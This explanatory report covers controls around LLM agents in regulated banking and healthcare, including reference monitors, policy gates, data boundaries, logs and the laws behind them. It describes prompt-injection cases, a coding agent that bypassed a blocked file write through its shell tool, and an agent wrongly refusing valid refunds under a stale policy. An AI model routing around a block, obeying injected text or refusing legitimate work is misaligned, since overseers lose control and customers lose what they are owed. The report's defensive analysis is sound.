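# Architectural controls for deploying language models in regulated settings: boundaries, approvals, logs and red-team tests

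## What are architectural controls, and why put them around a language model?

An architectural control is a restriction that software outside a language model enforces, or a record that it keeps, whatever the model outputs. Banks, hospitals and public bodies put these controls around their models because lawmakers and supervisors expect them to show what a system could reach, what it did, who approved it and how it was tested. The usual controls are limits on the data that reaches the model, limits on the actions it can trigger, points at which a person must agree, logs that reveal any later changes to their entries, and tests in which authorised attackers try to defeat the other controls. Engineers were working out most of these ideas in the early 1970s for shared computers, where the untrusted party was a human programmer.

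### From predicting text to moving money

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function from a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a probability distribution over the next token. A program builds a reply by repeatedly picking a token from that distribution, adding it to the sequence and running the function again. On its own, the model keeps nothing from one run to the next and has no side effects, so it can produce the sentence "I have refunded your £40" without moving any money.

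An LLM agent is a large language model connected to software tools, which it can call to read data or take actions. Developers list the available functions and their arguments in the model's input. To use a function, the model outputs a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format, such as one for a refund function with an account number and an amount. An ordinary program parses the request, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then runs again on the longer input, and the loop continues until it produces a final answer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, lists an agent's parts as the model, tools, external data, memory and planning workflows.

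The loop makes mistakes more serious. Someone can correct a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, whereas an agent that errs "has already acted" (Jing, 2026, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*). But in this loop the model only proposes a tool call and a different program carries it out, so software can check the proposal first.

Checking matters because of prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model follows the instruction. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed commands into a web form. Engineers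 could fix it properly because databases distinguish commands from data, and programmers can enforce that separation. A language model has no such division to enforce because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged component that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges. David C bases this conclusion on how the models work rather than on measurements. Developers train models to resist injected instructions, which can make successful attacks rarer but does not create the boundary between instructions and data that a database has. David C therefore advises designers to assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do.

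### A rule in the prompt and a rule in code

Suppose a bank wants no refund above £100 to go out unless a member of staff agrees. Its developers can write that rule into the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation. Or they can add a comparison to the program that runs the refund function, so that it stops any amount over £100. The two versions may behave identically for weeks, until a customer sends an email arguing persuasively that the limit does not apply that day. The model receives the written rule and the email in one input and can follow the email instead, whereas the comparison in code receives only the refund amount.

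Jing measured how often three models broke a rule of this kind and concludes that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism". Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance from security specialists at the SANS Institute, a training body, and Amazon's cloud division, who reach the same view: "The model is never the control."

Jing argues that a prompt and a filter for hostile text are not enough, because an action can be dangerous even when every input is trustworthy. An agent with a legitimate goal may still try to delete a protected file or reuse an approval it obtained earlier, and the filter won't stop it because the input contains no hostile text.

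Prompt rules are still useful. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz and Olive (2025) argue for combining fixed, deterministic controls with defences that rely on a model's reasoning. If the refund agent's prompt includes the £100 limit, the agent will propose fewer payments that the code has to block and make fewer promises to customers that it can't keep. The bank can sensibly put the limit in both the prompt and the code, as long as it treats only the one in code as a control.

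### The reference monitor

Code outside the model can be badly placed too, and computer security has had a test for that since 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its advisers worried about malicious users who had legitimate access and could write and run arbitrary programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out their answer, the reference monitor. This mechanism checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three conditions.

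- It is always invoked. If the check lapses for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same conditions themselves.
- It is protected from tampering. Once a program can alter the check, the check is worth nothing.
- It is small enough to verify. Analysts must be able to examine and test it completely, or nobody has grounds for certifying the system.

Anderson applied the conditions to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system was working on the program's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. By comparison, Jing's entire control layer for an agent is 1,635 lines of Python and a file of 17 rules.

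The idea applies to agents if the model takes the place of Anderson's malicious user. The design must not depend on the model's good behaviour, whether or not anyone believes it is malicious. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) formalises this by proving that the actions a monitor lets through satisfy a written policy, whatever sequence of actions the agent proposes. The proof assumes nothing about the model, but it does assume that the monitor intercepts every relevant action and describes each one correctly. If either assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds.

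Li and colleagues used Anderson's conditions to grade current defences. Rules in a system prompt met none of them. Methods that train a model to rank some instructions above others partly met the condition of being hard to bypass and failed the other two. Checks outside the model did much better in principle, but in experiments on three coding agents, Li and colleagues found gaps in deployed checks. Gemini CLI's file tool, for example, blocked writes outside a permitted folder, but in all five runs with a live model, the agent used its general command-line tool to write the file there. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had blocked the write. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that the agent can get around the file tool's restriction.

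The missing property is complete mediation, which means that every action passes through the check. A £100 cap inside a bank's refund function achieves little if the agent can also use a database tool to write to the payments table.

### What each kind of control does

Boundaries are preventive controls. A data boundary limits what information reaches the model and where information from the model may go. A command boundary limits which actions an agent can carry out, with which arguments and privileges. A policy gate checks each proposed action against fixed rules and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. Two older techniques leave the gate less to check. Least privilege gives a component only the permissions its task needs, and the operating system can run a program in a sandbox, which limits its access to files, networks and processes.

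An approval boundary is the point past which an action runs only after an authorised person agrees. It transfers the decision to that person, so it prevents harm only as well as they judge. *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, states this limit explicitly. Its monitor checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but assumes the reviewer's judgement is sound.

A tamper-evident log, which vendors often sell as an "immutable" log, is a record that lets an inspector detect later changes or deletions. It helps staff detect problems and reconstruct what happened, but it does not prevent them. In regulated work, detection and reconstruction can matter as much as prevention. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) give the example of consumer credit in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*. If injected text alters a lending decision, the applicant may already have a letter that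 gives the wrong reasons for it, and the lender has to be able to find and correct that decision.

Red-team testing consists of authorised attempts to make a system fail as an adversary would. It produces evidence about the controls that block or record actions in normal service, but does neither itself. Google's *Controls*, a published list for AI systems, therefore puts red teaming under "assurance" and agent permissions, user approval and logging under "application". Anderson pointed out that a "tiger team", the red team of the day, could reveal flaws, but that if it found none, the system's security remained unknown.

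Organizations can easily treat one kind of control as a substitute for another. A bank with excellent logs but no policy gate can trace how it lost money, but the logs will not have prevented the loss.

### One refund, from email to payment

Imagine a bank whose agent reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and issues refunds. A customer writes that the bank has charged a £40 card fee twice.

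1. The email arrives. Software matches it to a customer record and passes the model the message and an internal reference, leaving out the card number. This is the data boundary on the way in. It cannot shut out hostile text altogether, because the model has to read the complaint in order to handle it. Guda and colleagues had the same difficulty in a live system for checking new customers: a separate stage extracted only the required fields from each document, and a crafted value inside a field could still reach the model.
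2. The model proposes an account lookup. The function returns this customer's recent transactions and nobody else's, because the filter sits in the database query and not in the prompt. The SANS and Amazon guidance has a handy test here: if a person cannot pull up a record in the normal application, the agent acting for that person should not be able to either.
3. The model proposes a £40 refund. At the command boundary, the policy gate checks that the fee exists, that this customer paid it, that the bank has not already returned it, and that the money will go back where it came from. The agent has no function for paying an arbitrary account.
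4. The gate compares the amount with the £100 limit. It allows £40. It would hold £140 at the approval boundary until a named member of staff agreed.
5. The payment system issues the refund under an identity that belongs to this agent alone. Google has published a design along these lines for a support agent that issues refunds, with its own service account and a signing key that never leaves tamper-resistant hardware.
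6. Throughout, software beyond the agent's reach writes the log: the email, each proposed call, each decision of the gate, any approver's name, the payment. Refused calls belong in it as well. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attempt, so failed calls may be the earliest sign of one.

The red team works outside this sequence. Before launch and after each change, it sends the agent hostile emails to check whether money or data gets out and whether the log records it.

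The example is a hard case. David C recommends a rule of thumb from the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A customer may request a refund but not issue one, so under a strict reading this agent could only draft refunds for staff to send. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with reading accounts and moving money. A bank that deploys the agent anyway is relying heavily on steps 3 and 4.

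### What the controls do not address

If a hostile email gets the model to attempt a £40 payment to a stranger's account, the gate blocks it. Suppose instead that the customer lies and describes a correct fee as a mistake. The fee exists, the customer paid it, the bank has not returned it and the amount is small, so every check passes and the gate permits the refund even though the customer's claim is false.

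Adding rules helps only up to a point. The monitor in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* checks the effects it intercepts, not the agent's intentions, so the proof doesn't depend on the model, but the monitor can't detect a bad motive. *Kairos* (2026), which presents another monitor for agents, points out that whether an action is authorised often depends on where a request came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block actions will therefore let some attacks through or refuse some legitimate work. If the bank demanded documents for every £40 claim, it would turn away more honest customers and so raise the false denial rate, the share of legitimate actions that a control refuses.

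The reference monitor also depends on other security measures. Anderson assumed that these had already established each user's identity. The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), described the mechanism as a way to contain running programs, with other security components around it. A fraudster who controls a customer's mailbox may pass every check in the refund sequence, and the log may not reveal the fraud. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's excessive privileges to approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action.

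Some failures involve no attacker. In the deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, a superseded policy stayed in the document store the agent used for its rules, so the agent kept demanding extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. Adversarial testing had not found the fault, but an internal audit did. The audit also found tool-call logs that nobody could trace to the decisions they belonged to. Better logs would have fixed the tracing problem but only recorded the unnecessary verification requests. The refund agent could make a similar mistake by using last year's fee schedule and refusing customers whom the bank owes money. A log could record every refusal, but the policy gate would not catch the error, because an agent that declines to pay makes no refund call for the gate to check.

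## What do laws and supervisors require?

Hardly any binding law mentions LLM agents. Most of the duties that apply to them come from older rules, such as a hospital's duty to control access to patient records or a lender's duty to tell refused applicants why they were refused. Supervisors have begun to describe agents' permissions, approvals and tests in detail, but mostly in non-binding documents. A bank therefore has to distinguish between legal requirements, supervisors' recommendations, and what an examiner may ask about even though no rule requires it.

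### Law, guidance and examination

Statutes and the regulations that agencies adopt under them bind firms, and a regulator can penalise a firm for breaking either. Guidance is a regulator's account of good practice, and in US banking it lacks the force of law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, states in its policy on guidance (reproduced by CustomsMobile) that even inviting public comment on a document does not make it a regulation.

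Questions from examiners, the supervisors' staff who inspect banks, create no new duties, but a bank that cannot answer them invites closer attention. In June, The Daily Record (2026) quoted an unnamed source as saying that AI came up in every US bank examination. Regulators were not yet being prescriptive and mainly wanted to understand how banks used AI.

US regulators can act against "unsafe or unsound" banking practices even when a bank has broken no specific rule. A bank that ignored all guidance and let an agent drain customers' accounts therefore could not defend itself by arguing that the guidance was optional.

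### The gap in US banking guidance

From 2011, American banks managed their statistical models, such as credit scores, under guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the new guidance, banks still test a model before relying on it, compare its outputs with what later happened, and have independent experts challenge it. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

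A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition of a model also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. If an American bank ran the refund agent, the guidance would cover neither the language model, which is generative AI, nor the policy gate, which follows fixed rules. Under the footnote, the bank's ordinary risk management should still determine suitable controls for tools that the guidance does not cover.

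The agencies state in SR 26-2 that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, although they may act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from badly managed model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

Regulators have raised the threshold for criticising banks. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reproduces an announcement of a joint rule on unsafe practices and on "matters requiring attention", the formal notices that tell a bank to fix something. Comptroller Jonathan Gould said that examiners should put material financial risks and substantive violations of law ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. Examiners might therefore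 treat an agent's log that nobody can trace to a decision as a documentation problem until it leads to a financial loss or a violation of law. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap the higher threshold, warning that it could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

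### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. Executive Order 14434 had directed agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or SI, for the technologies they previously called artificial intelligence, and the OCC adopted the term. Under this terminology, an agent that refunds card fees is "agentic SI".

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars. Two components, human oversight and cybersecurity, each appear under two pillars.

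- **Purpose** covers the actions that a system may carry out. Its one component is defined purpose and permitted use.
- **Risk** covers the consequences if an output or action is unfit for its purpose. Its component is risk classification.
- **Control** covers ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions: human approval or monitoring, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance and cybersecurity.
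- **Oversight** covers who monitors the system and who answers for it. It takes in governance, human oversight, performance monitoring and reporting.
- **Resilience** covers detecting, containing and recovering from failures, through operational resilience and cybersecurity.
- **Assurance** covers evidence that the controls still work: testing, documentation, checks on vendors and internal audit.

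The OCC suggests that banks may sort their uses of AI into risk tiers based on the potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", which is roughly how much deciding and acting the bank hands to the software. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

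Under this way of sorting, architectural controls directly affect the tier. If the refund agent could pay any account, one successful injection could send customers' money to a thief without anyone checking the payment first. Removing that ability reduces the worst consequence, and the £100 approval limit leaves larger refunds for staff to decide. Switching to a more capable model would not change the worst consequence or who makes those decisions.

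Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a framework with some components that closely match these controls. Before deployment, a bank may document what an agent is and is not designed to do, who may invoke it, which data and systems it can access, which actions it can take and when a person must review them. That document would specify the data, command and approval boundaries. The framework also distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from one "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. It suggests treating the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker could try to get in.

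The framework usually uses the verb "may". It sets no expectations for banks and contains no enforceable standards, as Morrison Foerster notes, and banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the document. But examiners will have it with them when they visit, and Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. A bank would therefore be unwise to treat the sixteen components as optional.

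### State examiners and brokers' supervisors

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released its own framework on 16 September 2026, seven weeks before the OCC's. The framework creates no law but gives examiners questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers. It covers state-chartered banks and nonbank financial firms that hold state licences, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. It also covers the generative systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). By November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) was describing AI oversight as part of routine state supervision.

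New York goes further, because its cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers, Part 500, is binding. The state adopted it in 2017 and strengthened it in 2023. Firms must limit each user's access privileges to what that user needs, keep audit trails and hire testers to try to break into their systems at least once a year. They must also update their risk assessments when technology changes the risk materially. A New York regulator has said that the launch of powerful new AI models can make such an update necessary, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. Part 500 comes closer than any federal banking document to requiring least privilege, logs and adversarial tests, though it was not written for agents.

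American brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, mishandle sensitive data and take so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached an outcome. It suggests that firms monitor what agents can access, decide where a person must be involved, track agents' actions and limit their behaviour.

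The report relies on existing rules and creates no new obligations. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a broker to supervise its business, whichever tools it uses. The SEC's Rule 17a-4 governs how brokers store required records electronically. Since a 2022 amendment, brokers may either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep a time-stamped audit trail that lets an inspector recreate the original of any altered record. An agent's log falls under Rule 17a-4 only if it contains something brokers must keep, such as an order or a business communication with a customer.

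### Refused credit and the reasons for it

Lending software faces unusual demands under a much older rule, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. When a US lender refuses an application, it must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the complete application, and either give specific reasons or explain how to request them. A statement that the applicant failed the bank's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score is not specific enough. The rule's official interpretation adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

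Lenders must give the reasons they actually used to refuse credit, so a log can be legal evidence of whether a refusal letter is accurate. Suppose a lending agent refuses an applicant, the letter gives insufficient income as the reason, and the applicant complains. The bank's log shows that the agent read an income figure above the bank's threshold, and that a mismatch between two addresses triggered the refusal. This record proves that the letter was wrong. Had the log shown an income below the threshold, it would have supported the bank. Regulation B also requires lenders to keep the information they used in evaluating a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying the applicant, so a bank cannot leave out or discard the parts that contradict its letter during that period.

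However, a log of everything the model wrote does not establish why it refused a loan. When asked, a language model gives a plausible explanation, but this may not match whatever in the input changed the output. A lender can avoid most of this problem by having the model only extract facts from the documents and using fixed rules to make the decision. The reason for a refusal is then the rule that the application failed, which the log can record. The model can still extract a wrong or maliciously crafted value, as in Guda and colleagues' system, so the lender also needs to keep the source document.

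Regulation B does not apply to the refund agent because that agent does not lend. A bank may therefore need stricter logs for one agent than for another, even if both run on the same model.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes binding technical requirements directly on AI systems. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the relevant articles cover only "high-risk" systems and do not apply yet. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness, deciding eligibility for public benefits and prioritising emergency calls. The requirements for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

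Four articles matter most for architectural controls.

- **Article 12** requires that a system can automatically record events throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.
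- **Article 15** requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who try to change how the system behaves. The article names attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It does not name prompt injection, which fits the general description.
- **Article 26** applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. They must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

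The first three articles mainly concern the provider that builds the system. A bank that buys a credit-assessment agent therefore depends on its supplier to build in logging and a way to interrupt the agent, and has to secure both before signing the contract. A bank that builds its own agent has both sets of duties.

Six months is a minimum, and it is shorter than Regulation B's 25 months. However, data protection law discourages organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Banks must also store these logs with the documentation that EU financial law already requires.

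Annex III does not cover the refund agent, so a bank could run it in the EU without complying with any of the four articles. From December 2027, all four would apply to an agent that assesses loan applicants.

### Patient records and medicines

The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) sets binding rules on access and logging for American hospitals. It dates from 2003, and most organisations had to comply by April 2005. Its access-control standard limits electronic health information to the "persons or software programs" that have received access rights. An agent is a software program, so the standard already applies to it. The rule also requires a unique identifier for each user. A hospital that let an agent work through a nurse's account would defeat that requirement, because the hospital's records would attribute the agent's actions to the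 nurse.

The audit-control standard requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing health information. A hospital that stores every tool call but reviews none has met only half of the standard. The rule does not require a particular log format or tamper evidence, and it leaves much of the design to the hospital. Under HIPAA's separate Privacy Rule, staff and systems should use only the minimum necessary information for most purposes other than treatment. A data boundary around the model helps meet that duty.

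Drug makers work under a more exact rule on electronic records, Part 11 of the US Food and Drug Administration's regulations, in force since August 1997. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that show when an operator created, changed or deleted a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry. Part 11 also requires authority checks, so that only authorised people can use a system, alter a record or sign it. Each electronic signature must belong to one individual, and the signed record must show the person's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

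An agent could therefore draft a manufacturing record, but a named person would have to sign it. In 2003 guidance, the agency said that it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's own provisions on audit trails and validation, but that the underlying rules on medicines records would still apply in full.

### Britain and Singapore

A British bank using the refund agent would have to follow the existing rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers. The FCA said in September 2025 that it would rely on those rules and did not plan extra ones for AI. The existing rules are binding and fairly demanding. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the senior managers regime makes named executives responsible for parts of the business. Complaint-handling rules require a firm to investigate competently,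 diligently and impartially. A refund agent that turned away valid claims because of an outdated fee schedule could put the bank in breach of these rules.

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management that would explicitly cover generative AI and agents in all financial institutions. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, complexity and how far the firm relies on it. The last factor resembles the OCC's transfer of agency. The authority's guidelines are not law, but it considers a firm's observance of them when it judges how risky the firm is, so they carry more weight than SR 26-2 does by its own terms.

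### Principles or detailed rules?

Supervisors keep their guidance general partly because they think generative and agentic AI are advancing too quickly for definitive guidance, as Stanley (2026) reports in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. Stanley adds that banks must face the risks regardless. A rule that named a particular filter or model test could be obsolete within a year, whereas sorting agents by the harm they could do will still make sense after the next model arrives. General principles also let supervisors match their demands to the risk. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter supervision of low-risk uses (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for checking that these systems operate safely.

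Firms complain that such principles don't make clear what they must do. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* lists things that a bank may have to prove without knowing the standard of proof: whether it has an auditable inventory of every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and personal accounts; whether anyone reviews prompt logs for context as well as keywords; and who is accountable if an agent's decisions put one group of customers at a disadvantage. In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee made a similar complaint and asked the FCA for practical guidance on how its consumer rules and senior managers' duties apply to AI. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that US state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal banking agencies,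 which have kept agentic AI outside their guidance. Where states do legislate, firms face a different difficulty, which *Artificial Intelligence Models in Financial Services* (2025) describes as a patchwork of laws.

The complaint is more convincing for some questions than for others. No regulator could sensibly set the refund limit at £100 for every bank, but one could state how long to keep an agent's tool calls, or what an approval record must contain, without guessing how models will develop. Part 11 has specified the contents of a signature since 1997, and its definition still works for an agent's output. Detailed law doesn't guarantee certainty, though. The EU wrote binding articles and then postponed them by sixteen months, partly because the technical standards that would explain how to comply were late.

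A bank that has to build now can treat the binding duties on access and records as its minimum requirements, and use the OCC's components to prepare for an examiner's questions. The table matches each control with the duties it helps to meet. No control meets a duty on its own, and each duty applies only to the firms and uses described above.

| Control | Binding duties it helps to meet | Non-binding documents that point to it |
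|---|---|---|
| Data boundary | HIPAA access control and minimum necessary use; New York Part 500 limits on access | OCC components on data governance and privacy; FINRA on agents' access to data |
| Command boundary and policy gate | Part 500 limits on privileges; Part 11 authority checks; AI Act Article 15, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | OCC components on permitted use and cybersecurity; FINRA on limiting agents' behaviour |
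| Approval boundary | Part 11 signatures; AI Act Articles 14 and 26, from the same date | OCC component on human oversight; FINRA on where a person must be involved |
| Tamper-evident log | Regulation B reasons and 25-month retention; SEC Rule 17a-4; HIPAA audit controls; Part 11 and Part 500 audit trails; AI Act Articles 12 and 26, from the same date | OCC component on documentation and auditability; FINRA on tracking agents' actions |
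| Red-team testing | Part 500 annual penetration tests; AI Act Article 15, from the same date | OCC component on testing |

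## How does a data boundary limit what the model can see and leak?

HIPAA's access standard and New York's Part 500 both require organisations to limit what a program can read, but neither specifies how to do that for a language model. A model processes all its input as one text, and any fact in that text may appear in its output. A prompt can tell the model not to reveal a fact, but like any prompt rule, that instruction can fail. Software outside the model therefore has to control what goes into the text, where the model runs and where its output may go.

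### Permissions at retrieval

An agent gets most of its information by querying databases and searching document stores. The refund agent's account lookup already filters by customer, and its document searches need the same kind of filter. If an employee uses the agent, the filter should apply that employee's permissions.

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping these permissions in an object called a Security Context. Software creates one whenever work enters the system, whether through a chat, an alert or a scheduled job. It lists the user, the role, the permitted tools, the document collections the agent may search and the classification level it may read, and it has an expiry time. Retrieval, memory and tool calls all fail without one. A component can pass on narrower permissions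 but never broader ones. Memory needs the check because an agent that saved notes about one customer could otherwise recall them while working for another. The design has no production results yet.

### Extracting fields and replacing identifiers

Even a permitted record usually contains more than the job needs. The simplest version of the refund agent gave the model the customer's whole message except the card number. A stricter version sends only the fields that a refund decision uses. Guda and colleagues base their procedure on a lender's live system. The procedure extracts the fields, removes or replaces any personal identifiers it finds in them, and strips out any remaining free text. A final check stops the transfer if the result is not a class of data the model may receive.

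Removing an identifier is redaction. Replacing it with an arbitrary stand-in is tokenisation, and the stand-in is also called a token, although it has nothing to do with the pieces of words that a model processes. Suppose the bank receives this email:

> I'm Orla Brennan, card 4000 1234 5678 9010. You took the £40 replacement card fee on 3 March and again on 5 March. I was in St Brigid's having my hip done, and your colleague Tom said on the phone he'd sort it out. Please refund me.

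| Stage | Contents | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Raw email | The full text | The bank's mail store |
| Extracted fields | Orla Brennan; card 4000 1234 5678 9010; replacement card fee; £40; 3 and 5 March; other matters raised: yes | The bank's extraction service |
| Model's input | Customer C-58213; card K-90417; replacement card fee; £40; 3 and 5 March; other matters raised: yes | Wherever the model runs |
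| Token table | C-58213 is Orla Brennan; K-90417 is her card number | A separate database inside the bank, which the model and its tools cannot query |

The extraction step can use fixed patterns to find a card number in an email, but it generally needs a language model to work out which fee a customer disputes. Because that model has to read the raw email, it should run inside the bank, have no tools, and return only values that fit the fields.

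If the main model proposes a refund to C-58213, payment software inside the bank uses the token to look up the account. The tokens should be random. A token derived from the card number by a known formula gives little protection, because there are few enough valid card numbers for a computer to try them all. The bank also has to decide how long a token lasts. If Orla has the same token in every case, the model's provider can link her complaints. If she gets a new one each time, the model can't tell whether she has made the same claim before, so code inside the bank has to check.

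### Where the model runs and where data can go

Guda and colleagues call the model endpoint the hardest point to control, because another company often runs it, frequently in another jurisdiction. Data residency is the requirement that data stay within a permitted territory. EU law requires specific safeguards before personal data is transferred outside the European Economic Area. A bank can run a model on its own hardware, rent a private endpoint in a permitted region, or send an outside provider only tokenised fields. In Fatouros and colleagues' design, a gateway routes each request to a local or private endpoint, so the bank can change models without rewriting the agent.

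Guda and colleagues treat the redacted fields as no longer personal data. That can be true of the provider's copy if the provider has no realistic way to identify the customer. Under EU law, the bank's own copy remains personal data while the bank holds the token table.

Outgoing data needs a separate limit. The refund agent might be able to send replies only to the address on the customer's file, with no access to websites. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) adds a check on content. Code classifies the destination and lists the records the agent has read, and a checking model compares the outgoing text with those records. This can catch a paraphrase that a search for exact names would miss. The checking model outputs only "safe" or "blocked", since an explanation might reveal the protected record. The check can still be wrong because it relies on a model's judgement.

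A list of approved destinations does not restrict what the agent sends to them. Orla's mailbox is on the list, but the fraud team's notes about her account should not go there.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them to anything software produces from that data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents, using two kinds of label.

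A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data. When an agent combines two pieces, only people who could read both may read the result. If S(x) and S(y) are the sets of permitted readers of x and y, then anything that comes from both has the readers

S(z) = S(x) ∩ S(y),

and the agent may send z to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ S(z). Suppose that Orla, the refunds team and the fraud team may read her transactions, but only the two teams may read the fraud notes. If the agent drafts a reply from both, the permitted readers are the two teams. Code blocks the email to Orla however the model has worded it.

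An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. Costa and colleagues pair this label with a rule that a consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if all the data that influenced it is trusted. The confidentiality rule limits only where information goes, so it could not stop an injected instruction from triggering a payment that reveals nothing.

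Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used to produce an output, so the cautious approach is to give the output the combined labels of everything the model read. Orla's email is untrusted because anyone can write to the bank. Once the model has read it, the whole conversation is untrusted, and the integrity rule prevents the refund agent from ever paying anyone.

*Sightline* (2026) uses the term "label creep" for labels from inputs that did not affect the result, and estimates which inputs did. In tests on agents built on Qwen3-8B, Granite and Gemma, its method removed significantly more label creep than six of seven other methods. It kept the labels on almost all of the attack-related data, but missing even a few loses some of the certainty that makes labels attractive. The alternative is to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

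### CaMeL

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes giving tools only to a privileged model that never reads untrusted text. A separate quarantined model reads that text without access to tools. The quarantined model puts its answers into named variables, and the privileged model can pass a variable to a tool without receiving its contents.

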